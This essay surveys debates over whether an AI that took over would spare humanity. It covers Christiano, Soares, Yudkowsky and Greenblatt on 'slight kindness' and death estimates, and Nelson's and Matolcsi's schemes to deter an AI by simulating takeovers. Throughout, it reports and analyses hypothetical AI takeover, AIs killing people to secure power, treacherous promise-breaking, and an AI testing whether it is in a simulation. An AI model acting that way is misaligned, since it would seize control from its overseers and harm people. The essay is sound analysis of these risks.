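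Musk used a different argument in an interview released on 1 December 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he suggested that digital superintelligence might turn out to be fragile, and that humans, who have proved resilient on Earth, could serve as a safeguard. Keeping a backup is sensible, and humans might survive whatever destroyed the machines because they are unlike computers. But a paperclip maximiser would need a backup that resumed making paperclips, which human survivors would be unlikely to do. It would do better to store copies of itself in several places, on several kinds of hardware. The argument works best for an AI whose goal is for intelligence of any kind to continue, which is the goal Musk hopes to give it.

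According to 凤凰网's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类* (2026), a Chinese report of the same interview, Musk also suggested that aliens may not have contacted us because they find us too primitive, like travellers who sail past an island of chimpanzees, take one look and move on. This is hard to reconcile with his hope for AI. If a mind much more advanced than ours would lose interest in us after one look, its curiosity is a poor reason to expect it to preserve us. The travellers leave the chimpanzees unharmed, but they have no use for the island, whereas an AI might have a use for Earth.

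### Humans as a record, an exhibit or a pet

An AI might want to preserve its own history, including the species that built it. Yudkowsky and Soares think this unlikely, and point out that a record of humanity need not contain any living people. The AI could preserve human brains as if in amber, or record how the atoms in each body were once arranged. Musk similarly had Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* engraved on glass and put aboard the Tesla car that now orbits the Sun, to preserve human knowledge in case civilisation declines.

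Few people would count a file describing them as survival. Philosophers disagree about whether a working copy run from that file would be the same person or only someone who remembered being them. Even people who would count the copy as survival might not welcome it, because the AI would control when it ran and what happened to it. Yudkowsky and Soares can't rule out that an AI would occasionally run human minds under controlled conditions, or even sell the records to aliens, but they expect few of these outcomes to be happy.

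An AI that kept humans in a zoo or reserve would probably not keep many of the people alive today, since an exhibit does not need eight billion people. If it kept 10,000, about one person in every 800,000 would survive. The species would continue, which matters a great deal to some people, but nearly everyone would be dead. The survivors might have little say in how they lived. Yudkowsky and Soares note that even farmers who know their cattle individually do not let them choose their own mates, and a keeper who wanted a healthy or typical human population would have the same reason to interfere.

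Musk's example of chimpanzee reserves is weak evidence that an indifferent AI would set up something similar for humans. People created the reserves largely because some of them care about chimpanzees, and chimpanzees are still endangered. When Patel asked whether a reserve was the best humans could hope for, Musk said he thought Grok would want human civilisation to expand, and that he would tell it to remember who its "daddy" was. He had switched from relying on the AI's curiosity to relying on its gratitude, or on his own ability to give it the right values.

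Pets often live better than farm or zoo animals, but people keep them out of affection, which an indifferent optimiser would not have. The hope that an AI would look after us as parents look after children also assumes affection. Even affection would protect us only if it were of the right kind. Soares writes that humans would be safe with an AI that enjoyed having them around, provided it enjoyed them more than whatever puppets it could make from their bodies. People who love dogs have bred some of them with faces so flat that they struggle to breathe. Soares expects that people who set out to preserve nature might also change it deeply, for example to stop wild animals from suffering. He thinks an AI fond of something like humans might similarly improve us until we were no longer human.

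## Would it spare the Earth out of slight kindness, since the cost is so small?

An AI that controlled the solar system could leave Earth alone and still have almost all of it. Many people find this reassuring, even if they accept that such an AI would have no use for humans. They suppose that if killing people would gain the AI almost nothing, it would need to care about them only very slightly to let them live.

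### What it would cost to leave Earth alone

The Sun is by far the largest source of energy near Earth. An AI that wanted as much of that energy as possible could build a Dyson swarm, a vast set of collectors that surrounds a star and captures most of its light. Earth would then freeze unless the AI left a gap for it.

Earth's share of the light is easy to work out. Seen from the Sun, Earth is a disc with a radius R of about 6,400 kilometres, at a distance d of about 150 million kilometres. By the time sunlight has travelled that far, it has spread over a sphere of radius d. Earth's share is the area of the disc divided by the area of the sphere:

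πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to $77, which is the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and he expects Arnault to refuse a stranger who asks for it. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, his money would run out after about two billion gifts, and there are far more things than that to spend $77 on.

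The gap could be larger than this. Earth moves, and each collector in a swarm follows its own orbit, so it might be simplest to leave a permanent gap along Earth's whole orbit. That gap would be a strip 2R wide and 2πd long. It would take up R / d of the sphere, or about 4 parts in 100,000. The same share of Arnault's fortune would be about $7 million. Collectors much closer to the Sun would need a wider gap, because the Sun is about a hundred times as wide as Earth and the light from its edges reaches us at a slant. An AI could avoid losing most of this sunlight by steering its collectors out of the way.

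An AI that planned to spread to other galaxies might care more about delay, because the universe is expanding and some galaxies pass permanently out of reach while it waits. Factories growing at full speed might boil the oceans, so the AI would have to slow down or move people into shelters to keep them alive. In 2023 Paul Christiano guessed that the delay from keeping Earth habitable would be closer to a month than a year. He thought a climate wrecked by rapid industrial growth was more likely to kill people than a Dyson swarm.

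Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, reaches similar figures in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. He estimates that keeping people alive would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of everything it could ever reach. Keeping people only as uploads, meaning working copies of their brains on computers, might use about a trillionth.

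### Why a low price is not enough

None of these figures gives the AI a reason to pay. Suppose that v is the value it places on human survival and c is what human survival would cost it, both measured by its own goal. It spares people only if

v > c

The small sacrifice matters only if v, the weight the optimiser puts on humans, is above zero, in which case even a tiny v may be enough. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Arnault, who could easily spend $77 on a cookie "if he wanted to". He adds that 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that falls on Earth, would be enough to run the bodies of everyone alive. An AI that wanted people alive would therefore not need a large solar system to support them.

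Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that Arnault was a poor example of a miser. One estimated that he had given about $100 million to charity, or around 0.1% of his wealth, which is more than a million times the sum in the example. Anyone who predicted that such a rich man would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right. Another commenter pointed out that humans would be asking only to keep what they already have, and expected the real Arnault to grant such a request.

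Yudkowsky's defenders answered that rich people give to causes they have chosen, and that an AI might not choose humanity. One imagined a distant successor to today's AI models explaining that if it gave humans a planet, every earlier model would want one too. The imagined AI then asked how much humans had spent on preserving the Neanderthals. But humans would stand out among billions of possible causes because they would have built the first of these systems and live on a planet that the AI would have to take apart, so it would have to decide what to do with them. Arnault's charity shows that one human's v is above zero for some strangers, but the commenter who raised it agreed that it proves nothing about superintelligences, so whether an AI's v would also be above zero remains an open question.

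The inequality also assumes that the AI can always use a little more energy. An AI that could fully satisfy its goal might stop growing before it needed Earth's share, and people would survive even if it didn't care about them. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to behave like the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn but has no feelings about pawns. A commenter replied with the example of AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players. Its designers trained it to win, regardless of the margin. A professional who studied its games against itself often saw it give points away near the end, turning a lead of 2.5 points into a win by half a point.

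AlphaGo shows that a very capable system can ignore gains that make no difference to its goal. Yudkowsky answers that an AI with a hundred goals would still keep seeking resources if it could never fully satisfy just one of them. He adds that a lazy AI might build a successor that was not lazy, if that took the least effort. A company whose AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel would also consider it a failure and build another. These are good reasons not to rely on AI systems being easily satisfied, though they don't establish how many would be.

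### How kind are people to the weak?

The comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* contain a long argument from 2023 about the likely size of v. Christiano objected to the suggestion that an AI would care so little about humans that it would use them for their atoms. He was defending only slight kindness, which means using a tiny share of one's resources to give weaker existing beings what they want. Soares called this "pseudokindness" because he thought the word "kindness" had too many other associations.

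Christiano's evidence was the way people treat animals. People kill cows to get something else they want, but they would not do it for an arbitrarily small benefit. Some people also care a little about what the cows want. He was confident that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources protecting the preferences of weak beings.

The world produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a millionth of that is about $100 million. A single large conservation charity can spend more, although much of its money protects species and landscapes that people enjoy rather than giving animals what they want. A trillionth is about $100 a year from all of humanity combined. Christiano understood Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. He found this surprising, given that the one highly intelligent species we know of spends at least a million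 times as much.

He also argued from the fact that people have many separate desires that do not fit together well. If an AI ends up the same way, each desire is another chance for it to favour weak beings that already exist, and even a very weak preference for them would be enough. Training would put almost no pressure on such a preference, since it would barely affect the AI's performance. Christiano could see how arguments about human peculiarities might bring the chance of slight kindness down to about 50% or somewhat lower, but not close to zero.

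A sceptic could accuse Christiano of the Texas sharpshooter fallacy, named after a man who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Every species has quirks, and each might suppose that other minds share them. Christiano agreed that this objection would defeat someone who expected an AI to like art because humans do, since people ask about art only because they happen to like it. But any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it, whether or not the species was kind. So humans do not ask the question because they are kind, and their kindness is a fair sample, though only a sample of one.

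### The accidents that made people kind

Yudkowsky thinks people are kind because of a series of accidents that would be unlikely to recur in the development of another mind. He and Soares describe some of them in *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their 2025 book, beginning with the way people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. Our ancestors had to predict one another to tell friends from traitors, and each already had a human brain to use as a model. They evolved to imagine what another person felt, a shortcut that never fully separated the imagined feelings from their own.

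An AI cannot take this shortcut at the start of its training, because it does not have a humanlike brain then. It has no toes and no nerves that signal pain, so it has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to the difference between human and robot arms. Someone who knew only human arms might think every arm needs blood, but a robot arm does the same work without any.

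They also suggest that people's feelings for friends, lovers and family blurred into a general goodwill because early humans were not clever enough to keep exact accounts. Aliens who were good at mathematics before they lived in large groups might care differently about relatives who shared half their genes and relatives who shared an eighth, and not care about outsiders at all. Cultural accidents also played a part. The Christian belief that God made all human beings helped to end slavery, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that every path would have led people to care about everyone. They would be saddened but not shocked if only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders like us, and they think such concern is much less likely still to appear by itself in an AI. Soares had argued in an earlier essay, *Niceness is unnatural*, that there are many ways to get the benefits kindness gave our ancestors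 without being kind.

Christiano had already replied to a similar list by Yudkowsky, which by his count had about ten items. He objected that nobody had shown these accidents to be unusually favourable to kindness. If ten unrelated facts about humans all made them kinder, he argued, there would probably be facts about another kind of mind that did the same. He could imagine AI systems having the same conversation about evolved creatures and concluding that it was silly to expect kindness from anything produced by natural selection.

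He added that a longer list makes humans look less exceptional. Suppose that a species' kindness is the sum of ten independent contributions of about the same typical size. Unusually large contributions would partly cancel out unusually small ones, so the total, relative to its average, would vary only about a third as much as a single contribution (the exact factor is 1/√10). A species far kinder than most would then be rare, and we would have less reason to think we are one.

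But this depends on the contributions adding up. If kindness required all ten accidents, and each had an even chance of happening, only one species in 1,024 would be kind. Christiano thought each item contributed to kindness without being required for it, and that seems right for most of the list. For instance, people who have never heard of Christian universalism still look after injured animals. Empathy is the item most likely to be necessary, because it is hard to say how much human kindness would be left without it.

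The example of slavery is weaker evidence than it seems, because ending slavery meant giving up a great deal of wealth, and in the United States it took a war. Slight kindness would require an AI to give up perhaps a billionth of what it could have. Many minds that would never have abolished slavery might still give up that small a share.

Christiano did find one of Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive. Evolution formed most human feelings before people were clever enough to notice when kindness did not benefit them, but developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable and might eventually train the kindness out. Christiano replied that this would happen only if kindness was a disadvantage in training, and that AI systems are in fact rewarded for treating people well. One reader wrote that Christiano's comments had made kind aliens seem more likely, but that Yudkowsky's argument about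 continued training still made kind AI seem unlikely.

### Many ways to give people what they want

Soares thought that if an AI were slightly kind in exactly the right way, devoting a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences, there was a decent chance that people alive today would have an enjoyable future. But he doubted that even humans had this sort of kindness. He might pay five dollars to give all the fish what they want, but if the same money could help the fish develop into beings that understood friendship, he would rather buy that, though no fish had asked for it. He guessed that humans who met a young alien civilisation would similarly try to teach it friendship rather than just grant its wishes.

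The instruction to satisfy people's preferences also leaves a great deal undecided. An AI might grant every wish as stated, so that only the most careful people survived their own wishes. If it came across a baby, it would have to decide whether the baby should grow up. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another supplement to the book, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several more possibilities:

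- It could hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It could count nearly all living things equally as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous animals.
- It could copy everyone into a simulated world and leave them alone there, until the first person to master the controls became a permanent dictator.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the AI's other preferences would also interfere with its kindness. Just as people who want to preserve nature might also want to make it less cruel, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably also want to change them in some ways.

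Christiano thought this gave a misleading picture of how kindness works. Most people who find that a creature hates their help will try something else. He imagined two members of a weaker species discussing humans before the humans arrive. One hopes that humans will let the species carry on with a trillionth of the universe's resources. The other is certain that humans will transform their society in a way as bad as murder. Christiano found the second prediction much less plausible, because people who try to respect others usually let them run their own lives.

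Two other readers suggested that an AI that did not know how to help people could leave them alone. It would still have to leave them some sunlight, but it would not need a theory of what they really wanted. Another commenter thought that "we don't want to die" was such a simple and deep-seated wish that almost any attempt to work out human preferences would find it.

Soares replied that he was worried about a more gradual process, in which people might agree to each of a long series of changes and end up somewhere they would have refused to go at the start. He compared them to teenagers with foolish philosophies and the power to commit themselves to those philosophies permanently. This is a real danger, but it arises only if people survive.

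He wrote that the conversation was moving him somewhat towards the view that an AI with unintended goals would keep existing humans and "warp them in some direction it prefers", rather than kill them. He thought Christiano's argument supported at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of this, but had not decided how much higher the chance was. His main guess was still that people would end up dead, though he was not sure he was more than 90% confident of it.

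In most of the examples Soares and Yudkowsky give, people are alive, at least at first. The examples are therefore better evidence that slight caring would lead to a bad future than that it would lead to extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares say the examples are only illustrations, and that they don't expect an AI to care about humans even this much. Survival might also be little comfort. One commenter on Yudkowsky's sunlight essay was troubled that people who hope a slightly caring AI will keep humans alive rarely mention that it might do so in conditions worse than death.

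### Would kindness survive reflection?

Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, thought an AI of roughly human ability might have something like slight kindness, but he expected it to lose this as it became more intelligent and examined its own values. He suspected that each word in the seemingly simple phrase "respecting the preferences of existing weak agents" would turn out to be confused. For example, it is hard to say what a rat wants, and a superintelligence might have the same trouble with humans.

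He also saw no strong reason for a very thoughtful mind to favour beings alive now over others it could create. An AI that was fond of humans might prefer an idealised version of them. He speculated that for an AI that had learned from text, the ideal might be a mind much better than any person at producing internet writing. Habryka expected that, after enough thought, he would probably stop giving special weight to the creatures alive in 2022. Because he was so unsure where his own thinking would lead, he expected different minds to reach very different conclusions.

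Christiano took this to imply that humans who thought for long enough would give up nearly all of their concern for existing creatures. He did not believe they would, and he suspected that most people would also find the claim hard to accept. Greenblatt said more bluntly that if Habryka was right, humans who reflected would choose to let humanity die out so that its resources could go to something better, even if the people wanted to live.

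Habryka answered with the analogy of someone from an earlier age who might find it strange that we do nothing for the gods in the sky or the spirits that make plants grow. We lost that concern because we stopped thinking in terms of gods and spirits, not because we became harsher.

The comparison shows that a concern can disappear without any change in values, but it applies poorly to an AI's concern for humans. People stopped making offerings to plant spirits because they concluded that the spirits did not exist. An AI that learned more about humans would still find that they existed, though it might discover that they were less unified than they seemed or that their preferences contradicted one another. It would then have to decide what caring about them meant.

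Another commenter thought that an AI with some kindness would try to preserve that kindness. Before making large changes to its own mind, it would consider where they led and avoid any it foresaw ending in something horrifying, for the same reason that a paperclip maximiser would protect its goal of making paperclips. But this argument covers only changes whose results the AI can foresee, and Habryka was worried about the ones it can't.

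### A slight preference or a share of the budget?

Christiano measured a mind's kindness by the share of its resources it would give. A commenter on the forum version of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* argued that an AI could care slightly about humans without giving them any share at all. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys peaches every time, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. An AI might similarly prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and still let them die because saving them would mean giving up a galaxy, which may be only a billionth of what it can reach but has about a hundred billion stars.

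In the inequality, c (what the AI gives up by saving people) grows with the size of the universe, but v (the value it places on their survival) may not. Suppose an AI values human survival as much as what it could do with one star. If saving people means giving up a galaxy, c is a hundred billion times as large as v. An AI that compares total amounts would not be swayed by Earth being a smaller fraction of a larger universe.

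Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of motive, one that leads an agent to set aside a billionth of its resources even after learning how rich it is. People seem to have motives like this. He doubted that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth for an extra galaxy. He agreed that an AI which cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would not spare humans, but did not think an AI had to be like that. The commenter thought the motive Greenblatt described suited humans and parliaments better than AI systems trained to maximise a reward. Neither had direct evidence about what a superintelligence would be like.

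A second commenter calculated how much computing an AI might give up by keeping one person alive, if it wanted to compute as much as possible. They assumed that keeping a person comfortable takes a hundred times that person's weight in matter. At a density of computation they considered plausible, that matter could perform about 10<sup>39</sup> operations every second, roughly as many as all the computers in the world today would perform in three billion years. Greenblatt replied by asking whether humans who kept control of the future would destroy a planet of aliens for its computing power if the aliens wanted to keep living there.

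The commenter offered a harder case, a planet of conscious beings who all believe that the best possible future is to build a paperclip maximiser and let it turn them and their children into paperclips. Many humans would want to stop them, by force if necessary, even though the beings would object strongly. Human respect for what other beings want therefore has limits, and an AI's respect for what we want might have limits that are worse for us.

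Competition between AI systems could also eliminate slight kindness. In a later discussion of the same debate, one commenter argued that AI systems will build further AI systems, and that those best at seizing resources will have the most successors. A small concern for humans would not help them seize resources, so it might disappear within a few generations unless the systems soon learned to cooperate. Greenblatt replied that a patient AI could compete just as hard as the others and act on its concern once it was secure. He was optimistic that the systems would cooperate before the competition went too far. But he accepted that in an all-out race, with the oceans boiling, keeping people alive might take more resources than a slightly kind AI was willing to give up.

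### How many people would die?

Greenblatt has put numbers on these considerations, though he describes his notes as low-effort and the topic as very speculative. He estimates that if there were an AI takeover, in which AI systems that act against their developers' intentions seize effectively all power, about half of the people then alive would die, with about a 25% chance that everyone would. He counts it as death if an AI changes people against their will so much that they become someone else, or does something to them that they would consider as bad as dying.

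| Cause of death after a takeover | Chance of very many deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% |
| An active wish to kill or transform people | 8% | 4% |
| The takeover itself | kills about 25% of people on average | 5% |

The last row of Greenblatt's estimates applies only if industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Slight kindness matters most for the first row. He thinks the AI is about 85% likely to have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and that such a motive is about 20% likely to fail to save them. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough to save them.

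A slightly kind AI could still fail to spare the Earth because it was impatient, or because several AI systems were racing one another. The AI might also never get round to it. Human organisations are usually bad at doing tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work, and an AI taking apart the solar system might be no better.

The figure of 85% includes motives that come from outside the AI, such as a bargain with some other powerful being that wanted humans to live. Greenblatt later separated these from the AI's own motives in the forum discussion. By his estimate, an AI that had taken over would probably not be kind enough by itself. He gave about a 35% chance that it would care enough for its own reasons to spend more than one ten-billionth of its resources on keeping humans alive. He had also become less optimistic overall, and raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion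 would kill more than half of humanity to about 35%.

Other people gave lower figures. One reader of Redwood Research's version put the chance that training would produce a suitable preference at about 1%. They reasoned that an AI would come to care about humans in the right way only if its developers had done most of their job well, and in that case it probably would not have taken over. Greenblatt thinks a small preference of this kind could appear without such effort, as it did in humans. These numbers are all guesses, but they reflect a disagreement about whether many minds would care about existing beings to some degree, or whether an AI would do so only if somebody worked carefully to make it care.

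Even a slightly kind AI might kill people while it was still trying to take over. Sparing Earth would take only a tiny share of its resources once it had won, but could reduce its chance of winning. Suppose it is willing to spend a billionth of its eventual resources on human survival, and that killing most people would raise its chance of winning by one in a million. The expected gain from killing them would then be a thousand times what it was willing to give up for them.

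One commenter thought starting a nuclear war might be the quickest way for an AI to take over, provided enough robots and factories survived. Greenblatt pointed out that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless. Others replied that coup leaders want a population to rule over and need to avoid horrifying their trading partners, whereas an AI might have neither reason for restraint. Greenblatt accepted part of this, but thought an AI that built up its power slowly might gain little from mass killing at any stage and would risk provoking a stronger response.

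In 2023, Christiano estimated that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In November 2026, he said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he thought there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). Someone who became more hopeful about how AI systems would treat people after a takeover would have no reason to think the takeover itself less likely.

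Christiano did not think his disagreement with Soares made much difference to how hard people should try to prevent an AI takeover. He considered the risk of billions of deaths unacceptable whether it was 10%, 50% or 90%, and thought losing control of the future would be a grave and irreversible mistake even if nobody died. He still objected to the confident claim that a takeover would kill everyone, because he thought it was wrong and that it drew people worried about AI into arguments where they looked unreasonable.

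## Would it spare humans as a bargain with other powerful minds?

An AI that neither cared about people nor had a use for them might still spare them if someone offered it something in return. Defeated humans could not make this bargain, because the AI could take whatever they offered. The offer would have to come from another powerful mind, perhaps one so far away that it and the AI could never exchange a message. The bargain does not require the AI to be kind, so supporters of the idea are not assuming that it has human feelings.

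### Trading without contact

Acausal trade is a bargain between agents who cannot communicate, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. Suppose that Clip wants paperclips, Flora wants gardens, and they control galaxies too far apart for any signal to cross. Each galaxy is suited to making what the other agent wants. Each agent could give up something it values at 1 to make something the other values at 10. Each gains a net 9 if both do this, and nothing if neither does.

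Clip can't check what Flora does, so it might seem better off doing nothing and hoping for free paperclips. But suppose Flora understands Clip well enough to predict its choice, and makes paperclips only if she expects Clip to plant gardens. Let *a* be the probability that her prediction is right. On average Clip gains 10*a* − 1 by planting and 10(1 − *a*) by not planting, so planting is better when

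10*a* − 1 > 10(1 − *a*)

which is true whenever *a* is above 0.55. If Flora can reason in the same way about Clip, both will keep a bargain that they never discussed.

A bargain doesn't require either side to like the other. In Yudkowsky's *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, a human faces a paperclip maximiser that cares as little about human deaths as people care about paperclips. Both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal.

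Philosophers disagree about whether Clip should plant. According to causal decision theory, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause, and nothing Clip does can cause anything in Flora's galaxy. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares developed, Clip should choose as if its choice also settled what an accurate predictor will conclude about it. A critical essay, *Functional Decision Theory*, objects that this requires asking what would follow if a mathematical fact were different, and that this question probably has no answer.

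Soares thinks that such trades are possible but that people expect too much from them. An agent like Clip cooperates only with those whose behaviour depends on its own. Clip would take any benefit from a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it and give nothing back, because the rock's behaviour doesn't depend on Clip's.

In his view, people who release an AI hoping it will share the universe are in the rock's position. They can't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one, so they would release either, and the treacherous one would end up with more. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, another supplement to their book, that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word. Soares thinks anyone who understood an AI well enough to verify its promise could probably build a friendly one instead.

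### From deterrence to payment

In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested a way round this problem on an internet mailing list. People today may be unable to predict an AI, but people who had already built a friendly superintelligence could ask it to make the prediction.

Nelson's blog page *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007) illustrates the idea with a coin toss. Alice can build a friendly AI. Bob thinks he can, but would accidentally build a machine that seizes the world to keep its reward button pressed. The winner of the toss builds the AI. Before the toss, Alice promises that if she wins, her AI will make a copy of Bob's machine and show it exactly what it would have seen if Bob had won. The copy will keep its reward only if it lets people live freely.

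Bob's machine therefore can't tell whether it is the original or the copy. Nelson assumes that the machine values a complete takeover at 1 and a takeover that leaves people alone at 0.999. The machine should leave people alone if it thinks there is more than a 0.001 chance that it is the copy.

The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar puzzle in 2004 about a villain, Dr Evil. As Nelson reports, Elga concluded that a rational Dr Evil should let himself be deterred, but was "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson thought that neither he nor his readers would accept such reasoning in their own lives, but asked whether an AI might. He thus at least avoided the simplest form of anthropomorphism, which is to use one's own reactions as a model of the machine.

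Nelson thought the plan's chance of success was small but large enough to be worth pursuing. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), he notes that an AI might destroy the world before considering whether the world was real. Its programmers might also have given it a fixed belief that it was not in a simulation, or its goals might refer only to things outside any simulation.

In 2023, Christiano took up the idea in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, writing that humans would trade away much more than a billionth of a universe to survive. They might make this trade by simulating AIs that wrongly believed they had won, and rewarding those that behaved kindly.

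David Matolcsi worked out a detailed version of this bargain in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). He imagines that humans somewhere build a superintelligence that serves them, and spread across a large part of the universe. They use some of their resources to simulate many societies that are about to build powerful AI. When an AI takes over in one of these simulations, they watch what it does.

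To earn the reward, the AI must prevent anyone from building a dangerous rival and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let people live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must make this change before it becomes intelligent enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. The watchers then reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms people, or starts testing whether its world is real, can expect at best a computer to run on.

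An AI that takes over our world could not rule out being in one of these simulations. If it makes the change and later concludes that its world was real, it can still conquer everything beyond Earth, but the commitment will already be part of its code.

### What the payment has to cover

Let *p* be the probability that the AI is in such a simulation, *r* the reward for sparing people there, and *c* the cost of sparing them in the real world. Sparing people pays when

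*p* × *r* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suppose *c*, the share of the Sun's output that the AI gives up by leaving Earth its sunlight, is 4.5 parts in ten billion. If the reward is ten times as large, the AI should spare people when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9%. If *p* is only 1%, the reward must be at least 99 times *c*, or less than one part in 20 million of the Sun's output. If the reward is the whole output of one star, a probability of one in two billion is enough.

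The AI could lose far more through delay than through giving up sunlight. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of the reachable universe, pass permanently out of reach each year. Allowing for aliens who might claim territory first, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in 100 million. He thinks future people could promise one part in ten million in compensation. The reward would again be ten times the loss, so the AI would still need *p* to be above 9%.

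The value of *p* depends on how often humans succeed and how many simulations they run. Suppose civilisations like ours keep control of AI with probability *q*, each success runs *N* simulated takeovers, and each failure produces one real one. Then

*p* = *qN* / (*qN* + 1 − *q*)

If half of all civilisations succeed and each runs two simulations, an AI that has just taken over should think it two-thirds likely that it is in a simulation. Putting this expression into the first inequality gives

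*q* × *N* × *r* > (1 − *q*) × *c*

Here *N* × *r* is the total that each successful civilisation gives up. A thousand simulations with a small reward achieve no more than ten with a reward a hundred times as large, so successful humans can't reduce this total by running more simulations. If a fifth of civilisations succeed, each must give up more than four times *c*. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible across all worlds would reach the same condition by adding up its gains and losses, without considering which world it was in.

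### Does the reasoning hold?

Matolcsi was replying to Soares's 2022 essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Some of the proposals Soares argues against fail even with generous numbers. In one, humans ask the AI for half the universe and promise to reward copies of it from that half. If they would give back 1% of the universe, the AI gets 51% by agreeing and 100% by refusing. Matolcsi accepts that this proposal fails. In his own, humans ask the AI for one planet in exchange for ten from worlds where humans succeeded without its help.

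Soares also argues that a sophisticated agent would not give in to threats, because agents that give in attract more threats. This applies to Nelson's plan, in which a disobedient copy loses its reward. Matolcsi says he is offering a gift, and that even an uncooperative AI should end up glad that it existed. That is convincing for a paperclip maximiser, which loses nothing in the real universe if it turns the gift down. It is less convincing for an AI that mainly wants to survive, because Matolcsi would give it at most a 25% chance of survival if it refused to cooperate.

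Another objection is that an AI could tell when it was in the real world. Soares points out that reality contains vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could run, and that it may be very hard to fake a real stock market's response to superintelligent trades. Matolcsi answers that the simulators would control a large part of the universe and would only have to fool a young AI. The AI also could not know how much computing power existed outside its world. Matolcsi admits that an AI might still ignore the argument and take the planet.

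The simulators might not want people spared. Soares asks why they would not instead reward an AI for pursuing its own goals well, or for making corkscrews. Michael Vassar raised a similar worry in a 2007 comment to Nelson. *Our Reality* suggests that our universe is a simulation run by something like a paperclip maximiser, which wants to learn what rivals it may meet in space. Such a simulator would learn most by letting each AI behave naturally, so it would have no obvious reason to reward kindness.

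Indifferent simulators would weaken the bargain by making *p* smaller, but larger rewards could make up for that. Simulators who rewarded the destruction of humanity would be a more serious problem. If they were as common and as generous as the friendly ones, the rewards would cancel out, and the AI would only have to consider what it would lose by sparing humans. Matolcsi thinks the descendants of a successful humanity are the most obvious candidates for running such simulations, since they would be particularly interested in this moment of history. This is plausible, but it is a guess, because no one has observed any simulators.

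### Can the successful worlds afford it?

Soares's best-known objection concerns the value of *q*. Someone may be 20% confident that humanity will succeed without believing that 20% of worlds like ours do. The outcome may already be nearly certain, even though we don't know what it is. He imagines that success would require 75 quantum events to go our way, each with a 50% chance. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every such event happens both ways in different branches of reality, there would be about 38 billion trillion failed worlds for each successful one. Soares concludes that the successful worlds would struggle to buy even one star for each failed one.

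They could still compensate the AI for Earth's sunlight. At 4.5 parts in ten billion of a star's output for each failed world, the total is the output of about 17 trillion stars, or roughly 170 galaxies. Ord's figures imply that about 15 billion galaxies are reachable, so this is about a hundred-millionth of what a successful civilisation could own. But they could not compensate the AI for even a one-second delay, because the average loss, added up over all the failed worlds, would be hundreds of thousands of times everything the successful world had. If humanity's chances are as bad as in Soares's example, the bargain works only if the AI doesn't mind being delayed.

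Matolcsi argues that the AI has to consider all the civilisations similar enough to ours to make such an offer, including those that diverged from our history 200 years ago, not just those that diverge from today onward. Some of them may have had much better chances of success. The simulators could also make some simulated societies unusually incompetent, or interfere with an AI's estimate of how likely humans were to succeed. An AI that calculated that humans had never had a chance would then have less reason to trust the result.

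Soares adds that the successful humans would not know what to offer. The AI in one failed world wants paperclips, the AI in another wants giant gold obelisks, and they can't tell which AI killed which people. This is a problem for a bargain that relies on prediction alone, but in Matolcsi's version the simulators see which AI emerges and give it planets to use as it likes. Simulating many kinds of AI does not weaken the offer, provided each kind appears about as often in the simulations as in reality.

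Some AIs would be impossible to reward. Matolcsi would not give planets to an AI that planned to do something atrocious with them, although he would try to find a substitute that it valued as much. He would also reduce an AI's reward with each person it killed on its way to power, but he accepts that losing a few planets would hardly restrain it at that stage.

### Rules among the powerful

An AI might also spare people without any specific offer, because other powerful minds expected it to. Bostrom's *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024) argues that such minds probably exist, given how large the universe may be and the chance that we live in a simulation. He calls them the cosmic host and suggests that they may have developed norms, much as countries have. A superintelligence would be better than humans at working out these norms. It might obey them out of self-interest, because the host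 could reward or punish it, or could adjust its own behaviour elsewhere based on what it predicted the AI would do.

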